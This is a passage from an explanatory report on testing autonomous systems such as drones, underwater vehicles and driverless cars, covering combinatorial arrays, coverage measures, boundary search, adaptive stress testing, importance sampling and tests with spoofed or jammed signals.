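| All sets of four | 53,760 | At least 304 | 508 | 8.5 hours |
| All sets of five | 258,048 | At least 1,216 | 2,044 | 34 hours |
| All sets of six | 860,160 | At least 4,864 | 11,197 | Nearly 8 days |

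In simulation, the team can therefore cover even the six-factor combinations suggested by NIST's data. It can't do so in flight, where covering the pairs takes about 21 hours and the triples about 100, before any repeats. If the team can make only a dozen flights, it can use a weaker kind of array that Colbourn and colleagues describe. With its 12 runs, every triple differs from one the team has flown in at most one of its three levels.

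The array has a limited advantage over picking levels at random. On average, 24 random runs would cover about 79% of the pairs. The array covers all of them in the same number of runs, and the team also knows that nothing is missing from the list.

In real systems, some combinations cannot occur. If the invented aircraft's radio link is cut from the start, the operator's answer can only be "none", so three of the 720 pairs are impossible. Deleting every run that contains an impossible pair would also remove that run's useful pairs, so the restrictions have to be given to the software before it builds the array. Grömping (2026), in *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables*, describes such restrictions as common but leaves them out of her constructions, and published minimum sizes do not allow for them either.

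The best arrays can also be hard to find. Charles Colbourn maintained the standard tables for years, but they disappeared from his university's website in 2025 after he retired and the university redesigned the site. The tables gave only each array's size and a brief note on its source, so Grömping, who keeps a copy from November 2024, is writing free software to rebuild the arrays. Most testers can use NIST's ACTS program, which generates runs for combinations of two to six factors.

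### Software that learned from data

NIST's failure counts come from conventional software, where a fault usually sits in a particular line of code and appears under particular conditions. A learned image model has no such line, and a description like "sun at 15 degrees, thin cloud" only roughly describes the millions of pixel values it receives. Two pictures with the same levels for all ten factors may give different results because a shadow falls across a roof in one. NIST recommends measuring combinations for machine learning too, and this is a good way to find gaps in a set of pictures. But passing one test of each combination is much weaker evidence for a learned model than for ordinary code.

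Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that combinatorial tests give misleading scores for learned systems. He imagines a model that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 900 dogs and 100 cats and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so a German customer would see an accuracy of 90.7%. Both testers scored the model correctly, but their results differ from this figure because their test sets did not have Germany's ratio of cats to dogs.

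A covering array has the same weakness when used to estimate a success rate. It includes a falsified satellite signal in about as many runs as a clear one, although the invented aircraft might meet a falsified signal once in a thousand flights. But Wiesbrock's argument doesn't count against using the array to look for failures. If the aircraft logs the wrong farm whenever the signal is falsified, the team wants to know, however rarely that happens.

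### Matching the method to the question

A covering array can show whether any combination of a few listed conditions makes the system fail. It is poorly suited to measuring how much each condition matters, because several conditions change between runs and there may be too few runs to separate their effects.

Designed experiments serve that purpose. The team changes the factors in a balanced pattern, repeats some runs to see how much the results vary by chance, and fits a simple formula to the results. Suppose the invented aircraft photographs a test pattern from two heights in two winds. In light wind, the smallest visible object is 12 centimetres across from 400 metres up and 16 from 600 metres. In strong wind, the figures are 14 and 26. On average, strong wind adds 6 centimetres and the greater height adds 8, but the effect of wind depends on height: it adds 2 centimetres at 400 metres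 and 10 at 600. If the effects vary smoothly, the team can predict about 17 centimetres for a medium wind at 500 metres without flying in those conditions.

For a smooth but complicated response, testers can use a space-filling sample, which spreads the runs evenly across the whole range of each factor to show what happens between the corners. In one common version, a team with 100 runs divides every factor's range into 100 slices and uses each slice once, so it tries 100 wind speeds instead of four. The Department of Defense recommends sampling simulations thoroughly for a similar reason. The results can train a fast statistical model of the simulator, which then predicts the outcomes of runs nobody has made. But with ten factors, even a grid with two values per factor needs 1,024 runs, so a thousand evenly spread runs are still far apart.

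A sample of scenarios weighted by expected use estimates how often the system will succeed in service. Wiesbrock shows how to build one for driverless trains. He divides the envelope into classes, such as tight curves or distant signals, and gives each class a probability. Listing the probability of every combination would be impractical, so he specifies how often each condition occurs, adds simple rules for how conditions depend on each other, and uses an algorithm to work out the rest. He then draws test runs at random from the resulting distribution. Ideally, each class is narrow enough to have a constant failure rate, though he admits that testers can hardly achieve this systematically.

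The probabilities can be hard to know. Timetables, maps and weather records help estimate them for a railway, but Sparrow and colleagues doubt that anyone will know them for a military autonomous system, even without an enemy. An enemy would also change them, since one who learns that the invented aircraft struggles with jamming at sunset will jam it then. Wiesbrock argues that any approximation is better than none, and reports that even rough estimates gave better results than combinatorial selection in his experiments. His argument is reasonable for routine survey flights over known terrain. For jamming, a single estimated success rate would mostly reflect a guess about the enemy, so it is safer to report results separately for each kind of jamming.

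### Can designed experiments cover a system like this?

In a 2018 paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit organisation that advises the Pentagon, Sparrow and colleagues argue that designed experiments cannot guarantee adequate coverage of an advanced autonomous system, and that the system's size is only part of the reason. The system combines its inputs, memory and mission in complex ways, so a small change in one of them can produce a completely different decision. In that case, results at the tested points do not show how the system will behave between them.

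The Department of Defense nevertheless relies on designed experiments. They are among the "scientific test and analysis techniques" that its regulations require, and its guidebook describes test adequacy and coverage as the most important challenge these techniques can address. The recommended process starts with the concerns of the people who will use the system or answer for it. The team then breaks the mission and the system into parts, lists all inputs and outputs, and builds a table of runs. It tests in rounds, using each round to plan the next. According to the guidebook, this finds the critical factors with fewer runs.

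The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The Department of Defense offers no guarantee and concedes that some learned components may have no underlying physical model that can predict their outputs. It also recommends other methods for the same problem, including automated searches for unusual failures. Sparrow and colleagues accept traditional testing for systems that depend on a few simple inputs, such as anti-lock brakes. They want testers to search the space for problem areas and record the machine's reasoning, but admit that searching may not be enough.

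In practice, the team needs to be able to predict results between its tested points, and it can check this directly. After fitting a formula to the invented aircraft's results, the team predicts the outcomes of, say, 20 new runs at points in between and then carries them out. The predictions will probably hold for picture sharpness or fuel use, which follow from physics. They are more likely to fail for the software's decisions. If the software abandons a site at an estimated position error of 300 metres, a slight change in the wind can turn a completed mission into an early return. Designed experiments work well for physical results such as fuel use, but an adaptive search is better for decisions. Sparrow and colleagues are right that neither method can guarantee coverage.

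### What a coverage figure counts

Coverage is the share of a list that the tests include, so readers need to know what is on the list to interpret it. For example, the 24-run array for the invented aircraft covers 100% of the pairs, at most 37.5% of the triples and about 0.002% of the full combinations.

Envelope coverage is the share of the listed operating conditions, or combinations of them, that the tests have included. Situation coverage counts the circumstances in which the system has to make a decision, including its own state. One such situation is being over the second site, in cloud, with 30 minutes of fuel and no radio. A single flight passes through many situations, and some arise only because of what the aircraft did earlier.

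Behaviour coverage counts the kinds of action the system took, such as circling, skipping a site, asking for permission or turning back. If the invented aircraft never restarts its camera in 1,000 runs, that behaviour is untested, even if the runs cover every kind of weather. Requirements coverage is the share of written requirements that at least one test could have shown to be unmet. It can reach 100% even if an important requirement was never written down.

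Code coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that ran during the tests. The Department of Defense considers it important for software components but warns that it doesn't necessarily show whether the whole system was tested adequately. It is especially uninformative for neural networks, which typically run the same code for every picture, so processing one photograph of an empty field may run nearly all of it. Researchers have instead proposed counting how many of the network's artificial neurons respond during the tests. Wiesbrock accepts that such counts can point to systematic errors but doesn't accept that they show the model is good enough for its job.

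Recent research on driverless cars shows how hard it is to measure these shares on real data. Mühlenstädt and Bause turn each traffic scene into a network diagram, with road users as points and relations such as "following" or "oncoming" as lines between them. A program then searches each diagram for 18 common patterns. The researchers compared 17,000 real scenes from six American cities with 2,050 scenes from a popular simulator. A car moving out from behind another at an intersection appeared in 8.2% of the real scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones. The simulator had too many scenes of one car simply following another, 42.3% against 31.8%. Within some patterns that both sets contained, certain speeds were almost absent from the simulation.

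Overall, the 18 patterns covered 62% of the points in the diagrams. The other 38% may be the most useful part of the result, because they represent road users in arrangements that nobody had listed. A team that counted only the 18 patterns could have reported full coverage and missed these arrangements.

Finding the patterns in video is slow work for people. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) used 90,000 short scenes from the driverless fleet of the company Nuro and a list of 68 kinds of traffic conflict. They trained a large vision-and-language model on a small labelled set and used it to label the other scenes. They then trained a much smaller model to reproduce those labels from data the car's software had already computed. The small model takes 7.3 seconds per scene, or about 183 hours for the whole collection, whereas a person needs at least 10 minutes per scene, or at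 least 15,000 hours in total.

The model's average F1 score was 0.80. This score combines the share of reported conflicts that were real with the share of real conflicts that the model found, and a perfect score is 1. About one reported conflict in five was wrong, which matters a great deal for rare events. If a log appears to contain three examples of a dangerous turn, all three could be mistakes, and the team would count a situation as covered when its cars have never met it. The reference labels came mostly from an automated tool rather than people, so the true error rate could be higher or lower. Yildiz and colleagues have built a good way to search a large archive, but a person should check the few scenes that support each rare entry.

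High coverage can also come from useless tests. Franco-Vivo (2025), in *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, placed simulated pedestrians beside a straight 99-metre road and counted a test as interesting if one of them stepped into a car's path while the car could still avoid a collision. Pedestrians who moved at random showed by far the widest range of actions. But with one pedestrian, only 3.8% of the random tests were interesting, compared with 16% when the pedestrian was trained by trial and reward. With five pedestrians, the figures were 22.8% and 40.2%. The road was very simple, and the study did not examine whether the car passed the tests. The results are still a clear reason not to reward a test team for the coverage figure alone, because erratic behaviour raises that figure quickly.

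### How 100% can mislead

Suppose the team runs the 24-run array for the invented aircraft and covers all 720 pairs. Somebody then notices that every simulated flight took place over green summer fields. Ground cover should have been an eleventh factor, with four levels (green, bare, ploughed and snow-covered). This adds 160 pairs, of which the runs have covered the 40 that include green fields. Coverage falls from 100% to 86% (760 of 880 pairs). Neither the aircraft nor the tests have changed, but the original figure counted only pairs from an incomplete list of factors.

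Leaving out ground cover had serious consequences, and including it would have taken almost no extra work. Colbourn and colleagues' 24-run array has room for twelve factors with four levels each, so the team could have varied ground cover without adding a run. When tests need to cover only pairs of factor levels, it makes sense to include a factor that might not matter.

Coarse levels are harder to fix. The hypothetical aircraft is tested with the sun at 5, 15, 35 and 60 degrees above the horizon. If reflections from greenhouse roofs blind the camera only when the sun is between 20 and 28 degrees, none of the 1,048,576 combinations will reveal the problem. Doubling the number of levels for every factor would increase the smallest known array covering all pairs from 24 runs to 72, and the one covering all triples from 112 to 512, and the new levels could still miss a narrow range.

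It takes less testing to treat each level as a band and pick a random value inside it for every run, much as Wiesbrock does with his track sections. The sun bands could be 0–10, 10–25, 25–45 and 45–70 degrees. If each band comes up six times in the 24 runs, the chance that at least one run falls between 20 and 28 degrees is about 97%. This works because the dangerous range is fairly wide and the reflections need no other rare condition. The runs would probably miss a range only one degree wide.

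A coverage report is therefore much more useful if it lists the factors, the levels or bands for each factor, the size of the combinations counted, and the conditions the team deliberately left out. Someone who knows the region can then ask about a missing condition, such as snow, before the aircraft flies in it.

### Dividing a fixed test budget

Teams rarely have enough runs for everything on the list. Suppose the team testing the invented aircraft can run 1,000 simulated missions and has to divide them among normal conditions, edge cases, denials and recovery. Dividing them in proportion to expected use would put nearly all of them into normal conditions and leave the dangerous cases almost untested, while an equal split would ignore what the team already knows.

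One workable way to allocate test runs is to hold some in reserve, give each kind of condition a minimum number, and divide the rest according to how much harm a failure could cause and how uncertain the team is about the system's performance. Here the reserve is 200 runs and the minimum is 112, which is enough to cover every three-way combination of settings across ten factors with four settings each. For normal conditions, the team weights its sample of scenarios by how often it expects each to occur in operation, because it wants to know how often ordinary missions succeed.

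That leaves 352 runs. The team scores each kind of condition from 1 to 3 for the harm that wrong behaviour could do over the aircraft's service life, taking account of how often the condition will arise. It gives a second score from 1 to 3 for how little it knows about the behaviour so far. It multiplies the two scores to get a weight for each kind of condition. The weights add up to 22, so each point of weight gets 16 runs.

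| Condition | Harm × doubt | Minimum | Extra runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 × 1 = 3 | 112 | 48 | 160 |
| Edge cases | 2 × 3 = 6 | 112 | 96 | 208 |
| Denied resources and actions | 3 × 3 = 9 | 112 | 144 | 256 |
| Recovery | 2 × 2 = 4 | 112 | 64 | 176 |
| Reserve | – | – | – | 200 |

The scores are judgements, and a developer who is confident about jamming may give it a low score for doubt. It helps to have operators, safety staff and testers score separately before they compare answers, and to require earlier test results to support any low score for doubt. A run that combines two conditions, such as jamming at sunset, should count only towards the condition the team knows less about, so that one run cannot fill two quotas.

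The team should also allocate the runs in rounds. After the first 300, for example, the jamming tests may all have passed while a frozen camera has twice led to a wrong picture. The team then raises the score for doubt about recovery from such faults and moves runs to them from the denial tests, keeping every condition at or above its minimum. The reserve is for repeating failed runs, testing repairs and trying factors identified late. Without it, testing each repair would use up runs meant for untested conditions.

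## Searching for edge cases nobody listed

Testers can search for failures that lie between the planned levels, like the one caused by greenhouse reflections. Suppose the invented survey aircraft is over the second site with 50 minutes of fuel, and its software must decide whether to fly on to the third. It would have a tailwind on the way out and a headwind on the way home. The aircraft can visit the third site and still land with its ten-minute reserve only if the wind is no stronger than about 10 metres per second. The team's list of factors has winds of 2, 8, 11.5 and 13 metres per second. In simulation, the aircraft flies on at the first two speeds and turns back at the other two, so it passes all four runs.

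A tester who notices that the decision changes somewhere between 8 and 11.5 can try the midpoint, 9.75. The aircraft flies on and lands with slightly more than ten minutes of fuel. The tester then tries about 10.6, the midpoint between 9.75 and 11.5. The aircraft flies on again but lands with 9 minutes and 40 seconds of fuel, which is a failure. Two extra runs were enough to find this failure because the tester used each result to choose the next run.

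A longer list would not solve the problem in general. Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues point out in *Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance* (2015) that nobody can list all of an autonomous system's responses beforehand, because the system works them out during the mission. Stankiewicz (2022), in *Path Planning and Performance Evaluation Strategies for Marine Robotic Systems*, shows how much an expert list can leave out. Former ship captains and other experts wrote 64 encounters between an autonomous boat and another ship. Stankiewicz then simulated 3,000 encounters, using the results of earlier encounters to choose later ones. The experts' list covered only a small part of the possible headings, speeds and distances, and revealed little about where the boat performed badly. Part of the difference between the two sets is due to their size, since 3,000 encounters would cover more than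 64 however they were chosen.

### The search loop

With one factor, a tester can choose each run by hand. With ten, a program does it in a loop:

1. Sample: run a small first set of scenarios spread across the ranges of all the factors.
2. Score: give each run a number, such as the minutes of fuel left at landing.
3. Model: fit a fast statistical model that predicts the score of any untested scenario and how uncertain that prediction is.
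4. Choose: use the model to pick the untested scenario that promises to be most informative.
5. Repeat: run that scenario, score it, update the model and choose again, until the budget runs out or new runs stop revealing new behaviour.

How well the search works depends heavily on how each run is scored. If the program records the fuel left, say 14 minutes in one run and 11 in another, it can move towards the conditions that reduced the margin, whereas a hundred results of "pass" wouldn't help it choose the next test.

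The rule for choosing scenarios also matters, because a program that always picks the lowest predicted score will run near-copies of the first failure it finds. Most rules therefore also favour scenarios very different from earlier ones. *ANTI-CARLA* (2022), which presents a test framework for driverless cars, describes a simple sampler that tries random scenarios and then tries others similar to any that cause trouble. *An Interaction-aware Evaluation Method for Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021) proposes judging a set of tests partly by whether it reaches separate regions of weak performance.

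### Boundary search

Boundary search concentrates runs where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in behaviour. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) to do this for American military test ranges. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version. They simulated an underwater vehicle that had to cross a two-kilometre area to a goal and reach a recovery point before its battery ran out. The six factors were the coordinates of three obstacles, each 400 metres wide.

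RAPT chooses the next run by combining the slope of the predicted score with the uncertainty of the prediction. The slope directs runs to boundaries that the model already predicts, and the uncertainty directs them to unexplored areas. A second program then groups runs with similar outcomes and picks out boundary pairs, which are neighbouring scenarios with different outcomes. For example, the vehicle might reach the goal in one scenario but give up and return in the other, where an obstacle is slightly further east. An engineer can compare the two runs to see what changed the decision.

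Mullins and colleagues checked the search on artificial problems whose boundaries they already knew. Where the boundaries were sharp, the search traced nearly all of them in fewer than half the runs that a space-filling sample needed. But going from two factors to three greatly increased the number of runs, so problems with many factors remain difficult even though the search reduces the runs they need.

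Random variation also weakens the method. Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019), in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, ran 40,000 simulated scenarios ten times each, with random currents and drifting navigation. The same scenario could succeed in one run and fail in another. When they increased the randomness in an artificial problem, the search gradually lost its advantage and spread its runs evenly. They addressed this by grouping runs by continuous measures, such as the distance from a waypoint, instead of by success or failure. The boundaries between decisions then stayed in place even when the vehicle's navigation was so poor that it consistently missed its target. This helps engineers distinguish a bad decision from a good decision carried out in the wrong place.

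A system may still fail on the apparently safe side of a boundary that testing has found. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that a driving autopilot that passes a critical test will not necessarily pass an easier one, and that none of the eight autopilots in its experiments behaved consistently enough to justify assuming it would. The team therefore also needs some runs well away from the boundary.

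RAPT has also guided tests of a real vehicle, as Mullins (2018) describes in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*. In November 2017, the laboratory took a small underwater vehicle to the US Navy's test site at Keyport. The team had simulated 120,000 scenarios but could make only 24 runs in the water, so it chose five boundary pairs. Before the trial, the team simulated about 2,000 slight variations of each chosen scenario and found several nearby boundaries that the first search had missed.

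The first pair concerned a waypoint too close to a no-go area. Both the simulated and the real vehicle failed to give up on the waypoint and entered the area. In the second pair, the real vehicle abandoned a waypoint as predicted but took a different route afterwards. The third and fourth pairs did not show the expected contrast at first, because the tide data had almost no relation to the real currents and the vehicle's speed differed from its simulated speed. The team had prepared modified versions with different time windows or battery levels, and these did show the contrast, although in the fourth pair the vehicle turned back earlier than predicted. The fifth pair matched the simulation, but bad weather prevented a repeat.

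The Keyport trial is good evidence that boundaries found in simulation can guide tests on hardware, but weaker evidence that RAPT would find unknown defects in a delivered product. The vehicle ran the laboratory's own software, and Mullins chose the pairs partly because they seemed easy to reproduce. He had no time to test intermittent software faults properly, so he left them out. The Department of Defense recommends using boundary search to choose real-world tests if the simulation is representative enough.

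### Adaptive stress testing

RAPT treats a scenario as a set of values fixed at the start, but many failures depend on what happens during a mission, such as a gust followed by a late radio message and a noisy sensor reading. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. Likelihood matters because almost any system will fail if anything at all can happen, as Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018). For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into the wrong lane at the last moment, but engineers learn very little from simulating that crash.

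The method divides a simulated mission into short steps. At each step, a program selects disturbances, such as wind or sensor noise, and receives a reward based on how probable they are. It tries to maximise

log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_T)

over sequences that end in failure, where p(xₜ) is the probability of the disturbance at step t. If the disturbances are independent, adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose the invented aircraft can run out of fuel after three independent disturbances that each have a probability of 1 in 10, or after one with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The first path has a total probability of 1 in 1,000, so the program should prefer it, even though it involves more events.

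The program learns by trial and reward which disturbances bring a failure closer. It does not need to see inside the software under test, or even the simulator, so it is practical for a test team that receives its software as a black box. Lee and colleagues' version controls only the starting values of the simulator's random-number generator.

The method's best-known early use was on ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them how to avoid it. While the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X, Lee and colleagues tested prototypes in simulated encounters between two or three aircraft, searching for near mid-air collisions. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines these as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The team reported the most likely cases to the developers, who could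 use them to improve the design and assess its risks. ACAS X later became an international standard.

They also compared ACAS X with TCAS, the older system it was meant to replace, by searching for encounters in which only ACAS X failed. The search excluded encounters in which only TCAS failed, so the results do not show that ACAS X was worse overall. The same kind of comparison is useful whenever software changes. For example, the team testing the invented aircraft could search for missions that the old route planner completes and the new one does not.

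Researchers have since applied adaptive stress testing to driverless cars, and others have developed related methods in which the traffic reacts to the car under test. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a platform that combines real and simulated vehicles and makes the surrounding vehicles more aggressive when the tested car copes well. This adjustment increased the frequency of hazardous events, defined as moments when a collision was less than 2.5 seconds away, from 2.64% to 5.80%. The gain is useful, but doubling the frequency of hazardous events would not be enough to find a failure that occurs once in 100,000 missions. The team also has to check whether real drivers ever behave as aggressively as the simulated ones.

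### Generated scenarios

The methods above vary conditions already built into a simulator. Generative methods can produce new events, vehicle movements or sensor images, often from recorded data or a written request. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 31 studies and ten earlier surveys. Some of the methods it covers use language models to turn a description of a traffic situation into a test that a simulator can run. Others use image and video models to create what a car's sensors would detect. *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2025) applies language-model agents to simulated drone tests.

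A cheaper option is automatic domain randomization, in which a program randomly varies conditions such as lighting, terrain and sensor noise. The Department of Defense recommends it for producing varied tests but warns that setting realistic ranges requires expertise. If the ranges are unrealistic, the program will quickly produce thousands of irrelevant scenarios.

Dangerous events are rare, so models that learn from recorded data have few examples of them. Their output can also be physically impossible. Zhou and colleagues warn that a language model may coherently describe vehicles moving in ways no vehicle could. According to the earlier surveys, checking generated scenarios is a major problem, and no standard measure of their quality exists.

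*WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,219 events generated by a traffic simulator, including collisions and sudden braking. Only 230 were valid failures of the driving software. Another 299 were plausible and dangerous but not confirmed as failures. The remaining 690, or 57%, were artefacts of the simulation, such as a car braking because the road on the simulated map was broken. A team that treated every event as a failure would have reported more than five times the number of valid failures.

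Cui and colleagues also made 360 requests to a simulator that generates camera images as the car drives, using two driving programs and six conditions, such as fog at dawn with cyclists. The simulator completed 304 of the runs, or 84%, and produced only partial results for the other 56. In one group of 15 requests, the driving program never responded, so those runs contained no evidence about its safety. The simulator completed 174 of 180 five-second runs but only 130 of 180 that were meant to last 7.5 seconds. The invented aircraft's full mission takes at least 53 minutes, so a tool like this could at most supply short episodes, such as the approach to a site in fog. The completion figures also don't measure realism, and even a completed run may look unrealistic.

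### Finding failures and estimating their rate

Like a covering array, a search cannot give the failure rate in service. The share of its runs that fail is usually far higher than that rate, because the search is designed to find failures.

Stankiewicz dealt with part of this problem by weighting each run according to how much of the test range it represented. With this weighting, his best boat-steering software scored below the threshold in 5% of the range for simple encounters. This describes the software more fairly than a raw count, but it is not a failure rate at sea, because it gives equal weight to common and rare combinations of heading, speed and distance.

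The direct way to estimate a rate is to count the failures in a random sample weighted by expected use. If the true failure probability is P and the team makes n independent runs, the relative standard error is

√((1 − P) ÷ (nP)).

This is the typical size of the chance error as a share of the true rate. For a relative standard error of 10%, the team therefore needs

n = (1 − P) ÷ (0.1² × P).

With P = 1 in 100,000, that comes to about 10 million runs, of which the team would expect about 100 to fail. At one minute per run, they would take a single computer about 19 years, or 1,000 computers about a week.

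Importance sampling can reduce this number enormously. The team deliberately simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. If p(x) is the probability of scenario x in service and q(x) is its probability in the tests, the estimated failure rate is

(1 ÷ n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) ÷ q(xᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it passes. The tests must give some chance to every scenario that could occur in service and cause a failure.

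Suppose the invented aircraft fails only when its satellite signal is jammed in a very strong headwind. The team expects jamming on one flight in 100 and such a wind on one in 1,000, independently, so both should occur on one flight in 100,000. In simulation, it applies each condition independently to half of the flights, so a quarter have both. To correct for this, it gives each failure a weight of 0.00001 ÷ 0.25, or 0.00004. In 300 runs, the team would expect 75 failures, and 75 × 0.00004 ÷ 300 gives the correct rate of 0.00001. The relative standard error is 10%, the same as with 10 million ordinary runs.

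The saving depends on knowing p(x). If an opponent jams the signal whenever the wind is strong, the two conditions occur together on one flight in 1,000, and the true failure rate is 100 times the estimate. The calculated standard error would still be 10%, because it covers only chance variation between runs. Running more simulations would reduce the standard error without correcting the estimate. Sparrow and colleagues' doubts about knowing such probabilities for military systems therefore apply here. The team can at least repeat the calculation with several plausible frequencies and report the range of results.

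A poor choice of q(x) causes a different error. Suppose a camera fault, unrelated to wind or jamming, makes the aircraft fail on one more flight in every 100,000. If the team does not make that fault more common in its tests, 300 runs will almost certainly contain no example of it, and the estimate will be only half the true rate. A broad search should therefore come first. It cannot supply the rate, but it can show which conditions to simulate more often. Lee and colleagues note that importance sampling has helped researchers find rare events faster, but does not use the order in which events unfold.

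### Sorting what a search returns

A search can return hundreds of failed runs that may have only a handful of causes. The team first repeats each run with the same software and random-number seed to check that the failure recurs, then sorts the results. The examples below come from the invented aircraft.

| Result | Example | Check | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Ten late returns caused by the same error in the wind estimate | Compare the recorded decisions; see whether one repair fixes them all | Count one defect and keep a few of the runs for retesting |
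| Unrealistic case | The wind reverses within a second because two weather files do not match | Compare with weather records and physical limits | Correct the simulator or the range and run again |
| Case no system could survive | The run starts at the third site with 30 minutes of fuel and a headwind of 12 m/s | Calculate whether any permitted action leads to safety | Remove it from the software's failures and investigate how it could arise |
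| Real defect | The aircraft flies on from the second site when it should turn back | Confirm that the conditions are realistic and a safe choice existed | Repair the software, repeat the run and search again |

Whether a case was survivable depends on where the test starts. The permitted route home from the third site takes more than 35 minutes in that headwind, so no software could land safely if the test starts there with 30 minutes of fuel. But if the software flew to the third site with too little fuel, the defect lies in that earlier decision. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* uses a similar calculation to find the distances at which a car cannot move forward safely.

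The team should also be careful about discarding cases because they seem unlikely. A wind that reverses within a second may be physically impossible, but an opponent might try to start jamming at the worst moment. Marking a seemingly unlikely case as rare and recording the assumption behind that judgement is safer than deleting it.

Duplicates are hard to identify. When Cui and colleagues audited the labels on a sample of 141 events, the labels matched exactly in only 41% of cases, mainly because of disagreements about duplicates. They identified artefacts without error. Two late returns with different causes may look identical on a map, so the recorded estimates and decisions are more useful than the flight path for identifying duplicates.

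Clustering programs can do the first round of grouping. Stankiewicz grouped the boat's poor results by score and by the conditions that produced them. The worst group involved a fast ship that ignored the navigation rules while overtaking on a nearly parallel course. He tried letting the boat speed up in an emergency, which improved its performance in those encounters. But a new search found that the change sometimes caused the boat to match the other ship's course and speed and be herded along beside it. Rerunning only the original failures would not have revealed this problem. Stankiewicz also tried 14 encounters on a real 29-foot boat, with simulated ships around it and a safety pilot on board. He chose these for variety, so they do not confirm either failure found in simulation.

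### Incident records and operators' experience

A search cannot vary a condition that the simulator lacks, and incident records are a good source of missing conditions. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) applies fuzzing (feeding a system unusual or invalid inputs) to small drones as they change state. Its references include reports of a British drone crash linked to satellite interference and of a drone that hit a firefighting aircraft during the 2025 Palisades fire in Los Angeles. NASA also collects incident reports involving uncrewed aircraft.

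The Los Angeles accident shows that a low-flying aircraft can appear where a survey team doesn't expect one, although it can't show how autonomous software would have behaved, because a person was flying the drone. Testers could try the invented aircraft in a similar scenario, in which a firefighting plane enters the survey area ten minutes after take-off and the notice closing the airspace arrives late. A search program can then vary the plane's height, its direction and the delay in the notice.

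Accident reports leave out most of the problems that operators avoided or corrected in time. To find these, testers can ask operators when they last overrode a machine, what had worried them, and which precautions they take that aren't in the manual. For example, a survey pilot might avoid one valley in the afternoon because the wind there changes suddenly. Testers should check such accounts against weather data or flight logs where they can, since people remember dramatic events better than ordinary ones.

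The Department of Defense also advises teams to regularly review failures from their own tests and look for patterns. For example, three failures that seem unrelated might all have occurred just after the aircraft switched from one navigation method to another. The team could then vary the timing of that switch in the next search.

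## Testing denied signals and denied actions

An aircraft switches navigation methods when an input it relies on fails. The input may disappear, become less reliable or give false information, and software that handles one of these failures well can handle another badly. The table gives examples for the hypothetical survey aircraft.

| Input | Lost | Degraded | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | The receiver reports no position | The reported position wanders by 100 metres | The receiver reports a steady position two kilometres from the real one |
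| Radio link | Silence | Orders arrive 20 seconds late | Someone replays yesterday's permission to enter closed airspace |
| Camera | No picture | Glare hides half the frame | The camera keeps sending an old picture |

### Why false data needs its own test

When a jammer completely overpowers the satellite signal, the receiver reports that it has no position. This gives the software a clear warning, so the test mainly checks how the software responds.

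A receiver gives no warning that a signal is false. It reports good reception and a precise position, so the aircraft can fly to the wrong place even if the rest of the software works perfectly. Testers need to check whether the software rejects the false signal and how far the aircraft strays before it does. They also need runs with a genuine signal, because software that rejects signals too readily will abandon missions unnecessarily.

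Todd Humphreys and his group at the University of Texas at Austin ran two well-known tests with counterfeit satellite signals. At White Sands Missile Range in June 2012, they sent the signals from about 600 metres away to a small, hovering uncrewed helicopter. The false position made the helicopter appear to be rising, so its software made it descend, and a safety pilot had to take over to prevent a crash. A year later, they slowly replaced the real signals reaching a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean with slightly stronger false ones. No alarm sounded, and the crew corrected what looked like a small drift. They ended up hundreds of metres off their intended track while the chart display showed them on course.

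The attack worked on both vehicles, but two successes are too few to show how often it would work on others. The yacht case is more worrying for a tester, because the crew had a compass and a view of the sea and still followed the display.

False data can come from a fault as well as from an enemy. If a camera freezes and repeats its last picture, the software receives a clear image of a place the aircraft has already left.

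Degraded data can also be harder to handle than a complete loss. If the satellite signal drops out every few seconds, the invented aircraft may keep switching between satellite and camera navigation, and its estimated position may jump each time. If the operator's orders arrive 20 seconds late, the aircraft flies 1.2 kilometres before receiving an order to turn. A team that tests only by switching signals off will miss both problems.

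### How long the signal is missing, and when

Suppose a jammer blocks the satellite signal while cloud hides the ground from the invented aircraft's camera. Like almost every aircraft with an autopilot, it also has accelerometers, which measure changes in its motion. The software adds up the accelerations to estimate speed, then adds up the speeds to estimate the distance flown. A constant error in the accelerometer, called a bias, therefore accumulates twice:

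position error = ½ × bias × time²

An uncorrected accelerometer bias of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, produces a position error of 18 metres after 60 seconds and 450 metres after 300 seconds. Because jamming that lasts five times as long produces 25 times the error, passing a one-minute test is very weak evidence that a system would pass a five-minute one.

The formula assumes that the aircraft flies straight and level and that its estimates of position and speed were exact when the signal failed. Real errors can grow faster, for example if the software's estimate of the aircraft's tilt is wrong and it counts part of gravity as forward acceleration. They can also grow more slowly, because good software measures the bias while it still has a satellite signal and removes most of it. The team should therefore measure the error in the real system instead of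 relying on the formula.

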